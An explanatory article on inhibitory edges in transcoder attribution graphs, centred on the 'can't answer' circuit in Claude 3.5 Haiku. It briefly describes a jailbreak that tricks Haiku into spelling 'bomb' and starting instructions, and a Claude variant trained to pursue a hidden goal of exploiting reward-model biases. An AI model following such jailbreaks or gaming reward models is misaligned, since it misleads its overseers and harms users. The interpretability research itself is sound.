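# Inhibitory edges and default-off pathways in transcoder attribution graphs

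## How an attribution graph describes a model's computation

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one output from one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the prompt, concepts that became active inside the model, and candidate next words. Its edges show how much each node raised or lowered the values of later nodes. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) developed it on a small 18-layer research model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a frontier model.

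One part of the model inhibits another when it pushes the other's activity down. Inhibition is harder to study than excitation because the graph shows only active parts by default, so it omits any part that inhibition has turned off completely. How much a graph can show about inhibition depends on how researchers build it.

### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. For each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part contains units called attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from it in proportion to that weight. Together, these weights form the attention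 pattern. The MLP part works on one position at a time and runs the residual stream through many simple units called neurons.

Both parts add their results to the residual stream without erasing anything, so a late layer reads the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. After the last layer, the model turns the final sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely.

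### Features in place of neurons

A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent far more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept across many of them. Although neurons are the obvious choice of nodes for a graph, a reader therefore learns very little from an edge between one neuron and another.

Researchers get around this by training a second network that has many more units than the model's layer. The training pushes nearly all of these units, called features, to zero on any given input. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that such networks often have at least 32 times as many features as there are dimensions in the activations they read. A person names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. The names are guesses, and some are wrong. Even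 in two-digit addition, where researchers can check every case, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it actually meant "6 plus 9".

### Transcoders

The second network in an attribution graph is a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) developed transcoders for tracing circuits. Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature belongs to one layer and operates in stages.

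The encoder is a list of weights that the feature applies to the residual stream at its layer. The result is a single number, the feature's input (papers call it the preactivation). That number then meets a threshold, which the feature learned in training. The threshold function, JumpReLU, lets the number through unchanged if it is above the threshold and otherwise outputs zero. With a threshold of 2, an input of 2.1 gives an activation of 2.1 and an input of 1.9 gives nothing. Finally, an active feature writes to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, through a separate decoder for each. In symbols:

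$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output, which sums contributions from all features at that layer or below. Training minimises the squared difference between the approximation and the real output, plus a penalty on feature activity. The penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token, and the largest for Haiku has 30 million, of which an average of 235 are active.

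A per-layer transcoder differs from a CLT only in that its features write to their own layer alone. It takes much less compute to train, because the number of decoders in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers. Many open tools rely on per-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), for example, uses them throughout its study of Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

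The choice between per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) changes what a graph looks like. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. The CLT graph is easier to read, but it may leave out part of the computation. The per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, and the CLT graph hides that interaction whether or not the real model relies on it. By the same logic, an inhibitory effect that a CLT shows as one edge may appear in a per-layer graph as several weaker edges spread over successive layers, so comparing edge sizes between the two would be a mistake.

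### The local replacement model

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the language model, built afresh for each prompt. The construction goes like this.

1. **Swap in the features.** Put the transcoder's output in place of every MLP's output. The result, the replacement model, can run on any prompt, but its small mistakes feed into later layers and compound.
2. **Add the errors back.** Run the original model on the chosen prompt. At each layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's output from the true MLP output, and add the difference back in as a fixed quantity. Each of these differences becomes an error node.
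3. **Freeze attention and normalisation.** Keep the attention patterns from the original run, whatever the features do. Do the same for the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each part reads it.

The result is the local replacement model, whose activations and logits exactly match the original model's on the one prompt it was built for. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoder learned the right mechanism.

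The payoff of all this is that arithmetic inside the stand-in becomes simple. A feature's encoder takes a weighted sum of the residual stream. The stream is itself a sum of token embeddings (the numbers with which each prompt token enters the model), feature outputs, errors and whatever the attention heads copied over. With the patterns frozen, the heads only copy and rescale in fixed proportions, so their share traces back to the same sources at earlier positions. Nothing non-linear stands between one feature's activation and the next feature's input. Each source therefore makes a separate contribution, equal to its activation times a fixed weight, and that contribution is the edge. The feature's input is the plain sum of its incoming edges. (Many open transcoders also have bias terms, constants that join the sum without belonging to any source.)

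Suppose a feature with a threshold of 2 receives 5 from a prompt token, 3 from one feature, −4 from another and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 4.5, which is above the threshold, so its activation is 4.5. If the negative edge were −7 instead, the total would be 1.5 and the feature would be inactive.

Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model outputs "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues' graph for Haiku shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the output "Sally", not why the head attended to it. Similarly, if one feature suppresses another by steering attention away from some token, no edge between them includes that effect.

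### Nodes and supernodes

Four kinds of node make up the graph:

- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position
- error nodes
- output nodes, for the likeliest next tokens

The open-source library circuit-tracer takes the ten most likely outputs, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node stops there. Sometimes nearly every path ends this way. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, error nodes dominated at the request's tokens, and they could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

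The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Software prunes it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, and an analyst then groups similar features into supernodes. In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, and all three features push the same later nodes, so they are grouped into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues wanted the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. Because a supernode reflects a person's judgement about one prompt, anyone checking an inhibitory edge between two supernodes should look at the individual features in each.

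### How close the replacement comes

Without the error corrections, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test is hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and because an error at any layer can change the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the error in imitating the MLP outputs, averaged over layers, was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. The Haiku figure matters more here because the best-known inhibitory circuit comes from that model.

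Published figures for newer transcoders mostly use a different measure, the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to prompt tokens rather than error nodes. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), who present the open CLT-training library *CLT-Forge*, report a score of about 0.8 on the small models GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs explained. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a CLT graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph for the same prompt scored 0.37. The models and prompts differ between the two papers, so these numbers do not establish progress. A score of 0.8 also does not mean that 80% of next tokens match.

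These measures don't always improve together. A joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind describes tuning a GPT-2 transcoder. The tuning brought the model's predictions with all transcoders in place much closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a simple linear correction on top. This reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs worse. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect what the model does. Across 13 open transcoders, they also found that many features are essentially single neurons, with reading and writing weights that line up with those of one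 neuron. These features account for over half of feature activity in late layers. They also tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start, while the other features vary more between runs. An inhibitory edge between two of the less stable features is therefore worth checking with a different transcoder before relying on it.

To test whether the stand-in works by the same mechanism as the model, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Edges that span only a few layers are therefore better supported than long chains.

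### Tools that produce these graphs

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library that computes an attribution graph for an open-weights model, prunes and displays it, and lets the user turn features up or down to see what changes. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make and share graphs without writing code. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint post. EleutherAI released a separate library, Attribute.

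The available transcoders determine what a reader can trace. The list below combines those on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which belongs to a fork of the library, with two other sets of CLTs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues trained one set at Google (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). The other is by BlueLightAI, and *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) cites it.

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
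|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | yes | yes, in two sizes |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | yes | yes |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | 0.6B and 1.7B base models |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 270M and 1B |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | none listed | yes |

Most of these tools also freeze attention patterns. Neuronpedia (2026) has since added graphs from the OpenMOSS group that trace attention as well. Claude 3.5 Haiku is not in the table because its weights are not public, so outsiders can read Anthropic's graphs of it but cannot recompute them.

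### Default-on and default-off pathways

A pathway here is a chain of features that leads to an output. A default-on pathway is active across a class of contexts unless something inhibits it. A car's seat-belt chime works this way, sounding while the engine is running until the belt is buckled. A default-off pathway stays inactive unless specific features excite it or remove what inhibits it.

Most of the features an attribution graph displays are off by default. For example, the features that promote "DAG" as an acronym stay inactive until a prompt supplies words with the right initials. The standard example of features that are on by default is a group of "can't answer" features in Haiku, which stay active unless features for familiar names inhibit them. Both labels are relative to a class of contexts, since a feature can be on by default in one class and off in another. A graph that lists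 only active features omits both the features that others have inhibited and the features that were never relevant, so a reader cannot tell the two apart.

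## What a negative edge means and how its size is computed

An edge in an attribution graph is one term in a sum, so a negative edge is a subtraction: the source makes the target's input smaller than it would otherwise have been. Ameisen and colleagues write the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} \;=\; a_s\, w_{s \to t} \;=\; a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}$$

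Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, the $W_{dec,s}$ are its decoders for the layers it writes to before the target reads, and $W_{enc,t}$ is the target's encoder. The Jacobian $J$ maps a change in the residual stream at the source's layer and token position to the resulting change at the target's, with attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs frozen.

Software works through this backwards. It starts from one target's encoder, and a single backward pass gives the edges from all earlier nodes. Then it moves to the next target. (Anyone implementing the method from the paper should note that its formula for a feature's total input adds up the $w$ terms. For feature sources, the sum comes out right only with the full edges $A$.)

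### Where the minus sign comes from

Hanna and colleagues note that JumpReLU and the usual alternatives, ReLU and Top-k, all keep activations non-negative. The sign of an edge between features therefore depends only on the linear weight $w$.

In the simplest case, the two features are at the same token position and the source affects the target directly through the residual stream. The edge weight is then an inner product of the source's decoders and the target's encoder, up to a positive rescaling. It is negative when the source writes in a direction opposed to the one the target reads, and this direct contribution has the same sign on every prompt.

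Attention adds a second part to the edge, which can change from prompt to prompt. Attention weights are never negative, but each head also multiplies what it copies by its own matrix, which can reverse a vector's direction. The same two features can therefore have a negative edge on one prompt and a positive edge on another, depending on which heads connect them. When the source and target are at different positions, the whole effect passes through attention, so generalising the sign from one graph is risky.

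Prompt tokens and error nodes have no activation to multiply, so their vectors enter the formula directly. Their edges can have either sign. A negative edge from an error node means that something the transcoder failed to capture lowered the target's input.

An edge in a CLT graph is also a net value. If a source raises a target's input by 0.7 through what it writes at one layer and lowers it by 0.5 through what it writes at the next, the graph has a single edge of +0.2.

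An edge's size is in the units of its target's input. An edge of −0.6 is large for a target whose other inputs total 1.5 and very small for one whose other inputs total 40. Comparing negative edges into different targets is therefore meaningful only after dividing each edge by its target's total input or a similar quantity.

### How complete inhibition disappears

In this invented example, a target feature has a threshold of 1.0, and a second feature inhibits it with a linear weight of −0.3. The table gives the target's inputs on three prompts.

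| Input to the target | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt token | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Exciting feature | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Inhibiting feature (activation 0, 2 and 6) | 0 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Error node | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total input | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Target's activation | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Inhibitory edge in the graph | none | −0.6 | none |

On prompt 2, the target is active at 2.1, and the edge of −0.6 is the amount by which the inhibiting feature reduces it. On prompt 3, the inhibiting feature is three times as active. The target's input falls to 0.2, below the threshold, so the target is inactive and gets no node. An edge needs a target node, so the graph omits any inhibition that completely silences its target, including the −1.8 edge here, the strongest inhibition in the example.

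The visible negative edges are thus the ones that did not silence their targets, which limits their size. On prompt 2, the target's other inputs add up to 2.7, so any inhibition of 1.7 or more would have pushed the target to its threshold or below, and the edge would be missing from the graph. We would expect a graph full of small negative edges if inhibition in the model were weak, but also if it were often strong enough to silence its targets.

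The graphs for prompts 1 and 3 both lack the edge, but for different reasons. On prompt 1 the source is inactive, so the edge is zero. On prompt 3 the edge is −1.8, but the software never computed it because it runs backward passes only from nodes in the graph, and the inactive target isn't one. A backward pass from the target's encoder would give the value, but someone would first have to guess which of the millions of inactive features to check.

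An inactive feature has not necessarily been inhibited. The target on prompt 3 counts as a suppressed feature because, without the inhibiting feature, it would receive 2.0 and be active. If the prompt token had supplied 0.9 instead of 2.0, the target would have been inactive even without the inhibition.

Because of the threshold, the effect of removing an edge can also differ from the edge's size. Removing the −0.6 edge on prompt 2 raises the target's activation by 0.6, but removing the −1.8 edge on prompt 3 raises it from 0 to 2.0. With that edge in place, the target's net input was 0.2, which was below the threshold.

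Something similar may be visible in the weights of a real transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features that appear in their graphs of addition prompts and computed the prompt-independent part of the weight between each of them and the features they connect to. They then checked, over about 150 million tokens of training data, which connected pairs were ever active together. Large negative weights were conspicuous among the pairs that were never active together. One explanation is that the first feature reliably suppresses the second. But many pairs with extremely large positive weights were never active together either, and inhibition cannot explain those. Millions of features share one residual stream, so some large weights arise by chance between features that are never active together. The data do not show whether inhibition or chance explains the negative weights, so a large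 negative weight is at most a reason to test for inhibition.

### Inhibiting an inhibitor

When a feature inhibits a second feature that inhibits a third, the first raises the third. Suppose the two linear weights are −0.5 and −0.4. One extra unit of activation in the first feature lowers the second by 0.5, which raises the third by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its edges, so a path with an even number of negative edges raises its endpoint.

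This arithmetic works only while the middle feature stays active. If the first feature silences it completely, the middle feature and both negative edges disappear from the graph. The third feature's remaining inputs still add up exactly to its total, so a reader sees only its usual excitatory sources and can't tell that it is active because an inhibitory input was removed. A default-off pathway can switch on this way, and the graph shows it only if the first feature weakens the middle one without silencing it.

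*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the methods paper, gives a partial example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces how the model produces the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for an English opening quotation mark have a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that promote "large" in English. Their stronger effect is indirect, through inhibiting features that lower "large" in English and raise its equivalents in other languages. For one English-quote feature, the strongest negative edge goes to a feature that raises "large" in Romance languages such as French and lowers it in others, above all English.

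Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that English is Haiku's default output language. As further evidence, they report that multilingual features have stronger direct weights to English outputs than to non-English ones. They also swapped the early language features of one prompt for those of a second language, and Haiku answered in the second language. The swap confirms that these features affect the output language, but it changes every path from them at once, so it does not isolate the route through two negative edges.

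### Negative edges to outputs

For an edge into an output node, the token's unembedding vector takes the place of the target's encoder. This is the list of weights that turns the final residual stream into that token's logit. The edge is the amount that the source adds to the logit or takes away from it. Its sign is harder to interpret than the sign of an edge between features, because the model's probabilities depend only on differences between logits:

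$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j$$

Adding the same constant to every logit $z$ changes no probability. A feature that lowers all logits by 5 therefore has no effect on the probabilities, although all its output edges are strongly negative. A feature that lowers the logit for "football" by 1 and the logit for "basketball" by 3 still multiplies the odds of "football" over "basketball" by $e^2$, or about 7.

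One remedy is to centre the logits by subtracting their average over the whole vocabulary. A negative edge then means that the source lowers a token's logit relative to the average token's. This helps, but most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to any given prompt. For small changes, a token's probability falls exactly when its logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average rise across all tokens. Suppose "basketball" has a probability of 65% and "football" 10%, and a feature adds 2 to the logit for "basketball", 1 to the logit for "football" and nothing to any other. The weighted average rise is 1.4, so "football" becomes less likely even though its edge is positive.

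Subtracting one edge from another is safer because any constant common to both cancels, so the result does not depend on how the software centres its logits. Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer so that a user can trace back from a difference between two logits as well as from single tokens. The centring does matter for graphs of single tokens, and a user can check it in the code that defines the output targets, which the current package keeps in `attribution/targets.py`.

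Negative edges to output nodes can also disappear. If a feature lowers a token's logit so far that the token drops out of circuit-tracer's top ten, the graph omits both the token's node and the negative edge that explains its absence. This is easier to fix than the similar problem with silent features because the reader can usually guess which rival token to include. The package documentation from Hanna and colleagues lists a demonstration of how to choose specific tokens as targets.

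The best-known negative edge to an output comes from the 18-layer research model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of sports in general, including football. The other starts from "Michael Jordan" and activates basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Because these two edges have opposite signs, the basketball features favour "basketball" over "football" whatever constant is chosen. When the researchers turned these features down, the logit of "basketball" changed a great deal, which supports the positive edge but does not separately test the negative one.

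Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows the same contrast across a hundred possible outputs. The researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small, gave the model "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and calculated each important feature's signed effect on every two-digit ending. One feature lowers endings up to about 12 and raises later ones, particularly those above 60. Its effect is almost independent of the starting year, so it raises 62 even when the war began in 1790. A second feature is active only for starting years between about 1706 and 1714, where it raises endings from 10 to about 30 and lowers larger ones. Goodfire's formula subtracts no average, so the exact ending at which an effect crosses zero is less informative than the difference between the effects on early and late endings.

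In the joint post on attribution graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that such narrow features are probably a by-product of training transcoders to be sparse. If so, GPT-2 may lower impossible years through one feature for 1711 and quite different ones for 1745. If a negative edge appears on one prompt but not the next, it is worth checking for other features that have the same effect before concluding that the inhibition has gone.

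A negative edge to an output can also mislead about which behaviour the source supports. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricks Haiku into spelling out "bomb" from the initials of other words and then beginning to give instructions. After one sentence, Haiku breaks off with "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions". In the graph for "However", one group of refusal features has a negative effect on that word but raises "I", the word with which Haiku usually begins a direct refusal. These features therefore promote a different way of refusing, though the negative edge alone makes them look as if they work against refusal.

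### Opposite effects from one feature

The sign of a direct edge can differ from the sign of the source's overall effect, because the source may also act through other features. For example, Haiku correctly completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27, partly through features for "4 + 5". According to Lindsey and colleagues, these features have two effects with opposite signs. By default they push Haiku to output 9, but when other features indicate that the expression has a further step, the "4 + 5" features also feed later features that use 9 as an intermediate value in computing 27.

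Whether the "4 + 5" features help or hurt the answer therefore depends on which paths one counts. To find their total effect on 27 relative to 9, a reader has to take the direct edges to both outputs and add the product of the weights along every longer path. For example, if the direct effect were −0.5 and the indirect effect +2.0, the net effect would be +1.5, and a reader who counted only the direct edges would get the sign wrong. Lindsey and colleagues take this graph to suggest a general strategy in which the model reuses the same arithmetic features, and features for the type of expression determine what happens to the result.

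Some late features become active just before a particular token, yet their direct effect strongly suppresses that token. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku has features that promote "Austin" and also one that suppresses it, even though "Austin" is the likely next word. A similar feature for "rabbit" makes "rabbit" less likely but makes the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate how confident the model is in its output. They do not know the exact role, why such features are so common, or why they are prominent only in late layers.

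Naming these features by the texts that activate them can produce the wrong label. The texts for the discouraging feature all lead up to "Austin", so the obvious label is "say Austin", but the feature's direct effect is to make "Austin" less likely. Checking which tokens a late feature raises and lowers takes a few seconds and is enough to find the mistake. It also keeps a reader from taking the negative edge as evidence that the model has a competing answer, since the feature may only be lowering a probability that would otherwise be too high.

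### How a supernode can cancel an edge

A wrong label causes more error once an analyst groups nodes into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge between two supernodes by summing the edges from all source members into each target member, then taking a weighted average over the target members. If the edges keep their signs, positive and negative ones cancel.

Suppose an analyst puts two features into a "say Austin" supernode, one with an edge of +1.4 to the output "Austin" and the other with an edge of −1.2. The supernode's edge is +0.2, so it looks like a minor contributor and the diagram doesn't show the inhibition, even though both features are active and both edges are in the underlying graph. Effects also cancel on the receiving side, where a source that excites one member of a group and equally inhibits another has an average effect near zero on the group.

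This is the practical reason Ameisen and colleagues prefer that a supernode's members affect later nodes with the same sign. The rule takes some care to follow because two features can agree in sign on one target and disagree on another. The "sport" features and the basketball features both raise "basketball", so a supernode that merged them would satisfy the rule at that output. But their effects on "football" have opposite signs, so the merged edge there could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on how many of each the analyst included.

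The number of features in a supernode distorts its edges even when all the signs agree. In the acronym example, the supernode for "say D" as the first letter has six features and the one for "say A" as the second letter has one, which accounts for part of the difference between their edges. For a claim about inhibition, it is better to report the positive and negative totals between two supernodes separately, with the number of features contributing to each. Otherwise, +1.4 from one feature and −1.2 from another would sum to +0.2 and look like a weak connection.

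## The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". When the user asks the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, Haiku apologises and says it cannot find a record of any such sports figure. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to "can't answer" features that are on by default, which are active for Batkin and inhibited for Jordan.

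Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced Claude 3.5 Haiku on 22 October 2024, and the model became available on 4 November, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The study appeared on 27 March 2025. Its case studies show that a mechanism exists in this one model. They are a selected sample, because the graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

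### An invented name

The prompt is "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." Haiku gives a 99.7% probability to "I", the start of "I apologize", as its first token, and 0.01% to chess, the most likely sport. Anthropic trained Haiku to begin its refusals with "I apologize", so tracing back from "I" is a reasonable way to find what made it decline.

Lindsey and colleagues found two pathways competing at this token. In one, features related to sport excite features that promote the names of sports. In the other, which is much stronger, "can't answer" features promote the apology. The "can't answer" features are named for the texts that activate them, in which the Assistant (the character Haiku plays in a conversation) questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information.

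Two sources excite the "can't answer" features:

- features that are active on Human/Assistant prompts in general, whatever the user asks
- "unknown name" features, which in turn receive input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a generic feature for first names

The "unknown name" label is less well supported than the other. Those features are consistently active on surnames, and the researchers inferred from their place in the circuit that they represent unfamiliar names, so citing the label as evidence for the circuit would be circular.

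The argument for calling the pathway default-on is that the general Human/Assistant features are present in every conversation and push the "can't answer" features up. But that push may not be enough to reach their thresholds. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.0 and receives 0.8 from the Human/Assistant features and 0.6 from the unknown-name features. It would be active for Batkin but inactive for a request that mentions no name, such as one for a poem about rain. The pathway would then be on by default for questions about people, but not for conversations in general.

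Counting how often the features are active across many varied conversations would settle this. Lindsey and colleagues made such a count for a different feature, in a variant of Claude that other researchers had trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during training. That feature, which represents those biases, was active on all 100 short prompts in Human/Assistant format, but on only one of the same texts without the format. This is direct evidence that the feature is on by default. The evidence for the "can't answer" features is a set of positive edges in the graphs of a few prompts, all questions about named people. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a circuit that makes Haiku decline "any given question", which is a broader claim than the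 graphs support.

The default seems to depend on the conversation format. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. Pretraining rewards any plausible continuation of a text, including a guess at an unknown person's sport. During fine-tuning, the model learns to avoid such guesses when it writes as the Assistant.

### A familiar name

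With "Jordan" in place of "Batkin", Haiku answers "Basketball" with a probability of 99.9%. Lindsey and colleagues checked each "can't answer" feature from the Batkin prompt on the Jordan prompt and found that every one was inactive or less active. Both the "can't answer" group and the unknown-name group were at 10% or less of their Batkin levels.

The Jordan graph alone would have given little reason to look for these features. Contrastive pairs help because one prompt can show which features to check in the other, as the Batkin prompt did here.

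The inhibition starts with features for Michael Jordan. They excite "known answer" and "known entity" features, which are active when the Assistant gets a question about something it is likely to know. Writing → for "excites" and ⊣ for "inhibits", the routes from Jordan to the "can't answer" features are:

- Michael Jordan ⊣ "can't answer"
- Michael Jordan → known answer ⊣ "can't answer"
- Michael Jordan → known answer ⊣ unknown name → "can't answer"

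Each route contains exactly one negative edge, so each lowers the "can't answer" features. The last does this by removing an excitatory input. Because all three routes start from the same features, the Jordan graph alone can't establish which routes are necessary in Haiku.

The known-answer features suppress the competing apology but do not supply the answer. A pathway specific to Jordan and a more general one triggered by the word "sport" both support "Basketball". The general pathway was also present for Batkin.

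They are not fully off for Batkin either, but at 28% of their Jordan level they are evidently too weak to stop the apology. Based on these numbers, the circuit looks more like a balance between opposing signals than a switch that a famous name flips.

### Turning the features up and down

To test the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues changed one group of features at a time and recorded Haiku's output. They had fixed the labels and groups before seeing these results. To turn a group down, they set its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. A transcoder feature never goes below zero by itself, so a setting of −10× reverses the group's normal contribution and makes it ten times as large, which is a stronger intervention than silencing the group.

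| Prompt | Change | Main outputs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | "I" (start of refusal) 99.7% |
| Batkin | known answer, +5× | Chess 51%, Tennis 14%, Hockey 9%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | "can't answer", −10× | Chess 39%, Tennis 11.5%, Hockey 7% |
| Batkin | unknown name, −20× | Chess 88%, Soccer 2%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | none | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | known answer, −20× | "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" or "Underspecified" 91%, "No" 5% |
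| Jordan | "can't answer", +20× | "I" 54%, Basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | unknown name, +20× | Basketball 99%, Football 0.4% |

For Batkin, all three changes had the effects expected from the circuit. The known-answer result matters most here because it tests the inhibition directly. When the researchers turned up the known-answer group, the other two groups fell to 13% and 32% of their normal levels, the probability of a refusal dropped from 99.7% to 9%, and Haiku named a sport. Chess was already the most likely sport before the change, so the change seems to have suppressed the refusal without adding any information about Batkin.

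Anthropic reports that these changes make Haiku claim "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess. Haiku consistently stops declining to answer, but the chess claim is less consistent. Chess is the most likely output in all three cases, with about half of the probability in one and well under half in another.

The Jordan results are weaker. Turning the "can't answer" features up produced a refusal 54% of the time and left "Basketball" with a third of the probability. Turning the known-answer features down should have released the "can't answer" features and brought back the apology, but Haiku mostly produced words like "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified". Lindsey and colleagues read these words as signs of uncertainty, and "Underspecified" may be as close to an apology as the one-word answer the prompt asked for allows. Haiku also produced "Playoffs", which is harder to read that way. The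 change left the direct inhibition from the Michael Jordan features in place, which may be one reason no ordinary refusal appeared.

The unknown-name features fit the proposed circuit worst. Turning them up for Jordan should have excited the "can't answer" features, but the probability of "Basketball" stayed at 99% and the "can't answer" features stayed at 8% of their Batkin level. The researchers could not get a refusal this way before the model's output broke down. Turning the unknown-name features down for Batkin cut the "can't answer" features to 7% of their original level and nearly eliminated refusals.

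One explanation is that the unknown-name features excite the "can't answer" features but cannot overcome the inhibition on the Jordan prompt, where the known-answer group was still at full strength. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +2 from the Human/Assistant features and −8 from everything related to Jordan. An extra +4 from the unknown-name features brings the total to −2, so the feature stays inactive. Another explanation is that the label is wrong, and the group represents something about surnames that happens to accompany unfamiliarity.

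The size of the intervention is also unclear, because it depends on which activation "+20×" multiplies. The unknown-name group is barely active on the Jordan prompt, so twenty times its activation there would be at most twice its Batkin level, a fairly modest change, whereas twenty times its Batkin level would be enormous. Anyone who repeats the experiment should report the activations along with the multiples.

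In the Batkin experiment, the unknown-name features were set to −20×, which actively pushed the "can't answer" features down. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the Human/Assistant features alone would have kept the "can't answer" features active if the unknown-name features had merely been silent. Setting the unknown-name features to zero would test that, and would be a fairer test of the default.

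Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they needed intervention strengths far above the features' normal activations to get interesting effects. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. That seems right to me, because if these edges accounted for most of the effect, smaller changes should have been enough.

### Asking for a paper

Haiku can hallucinate without being altered. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

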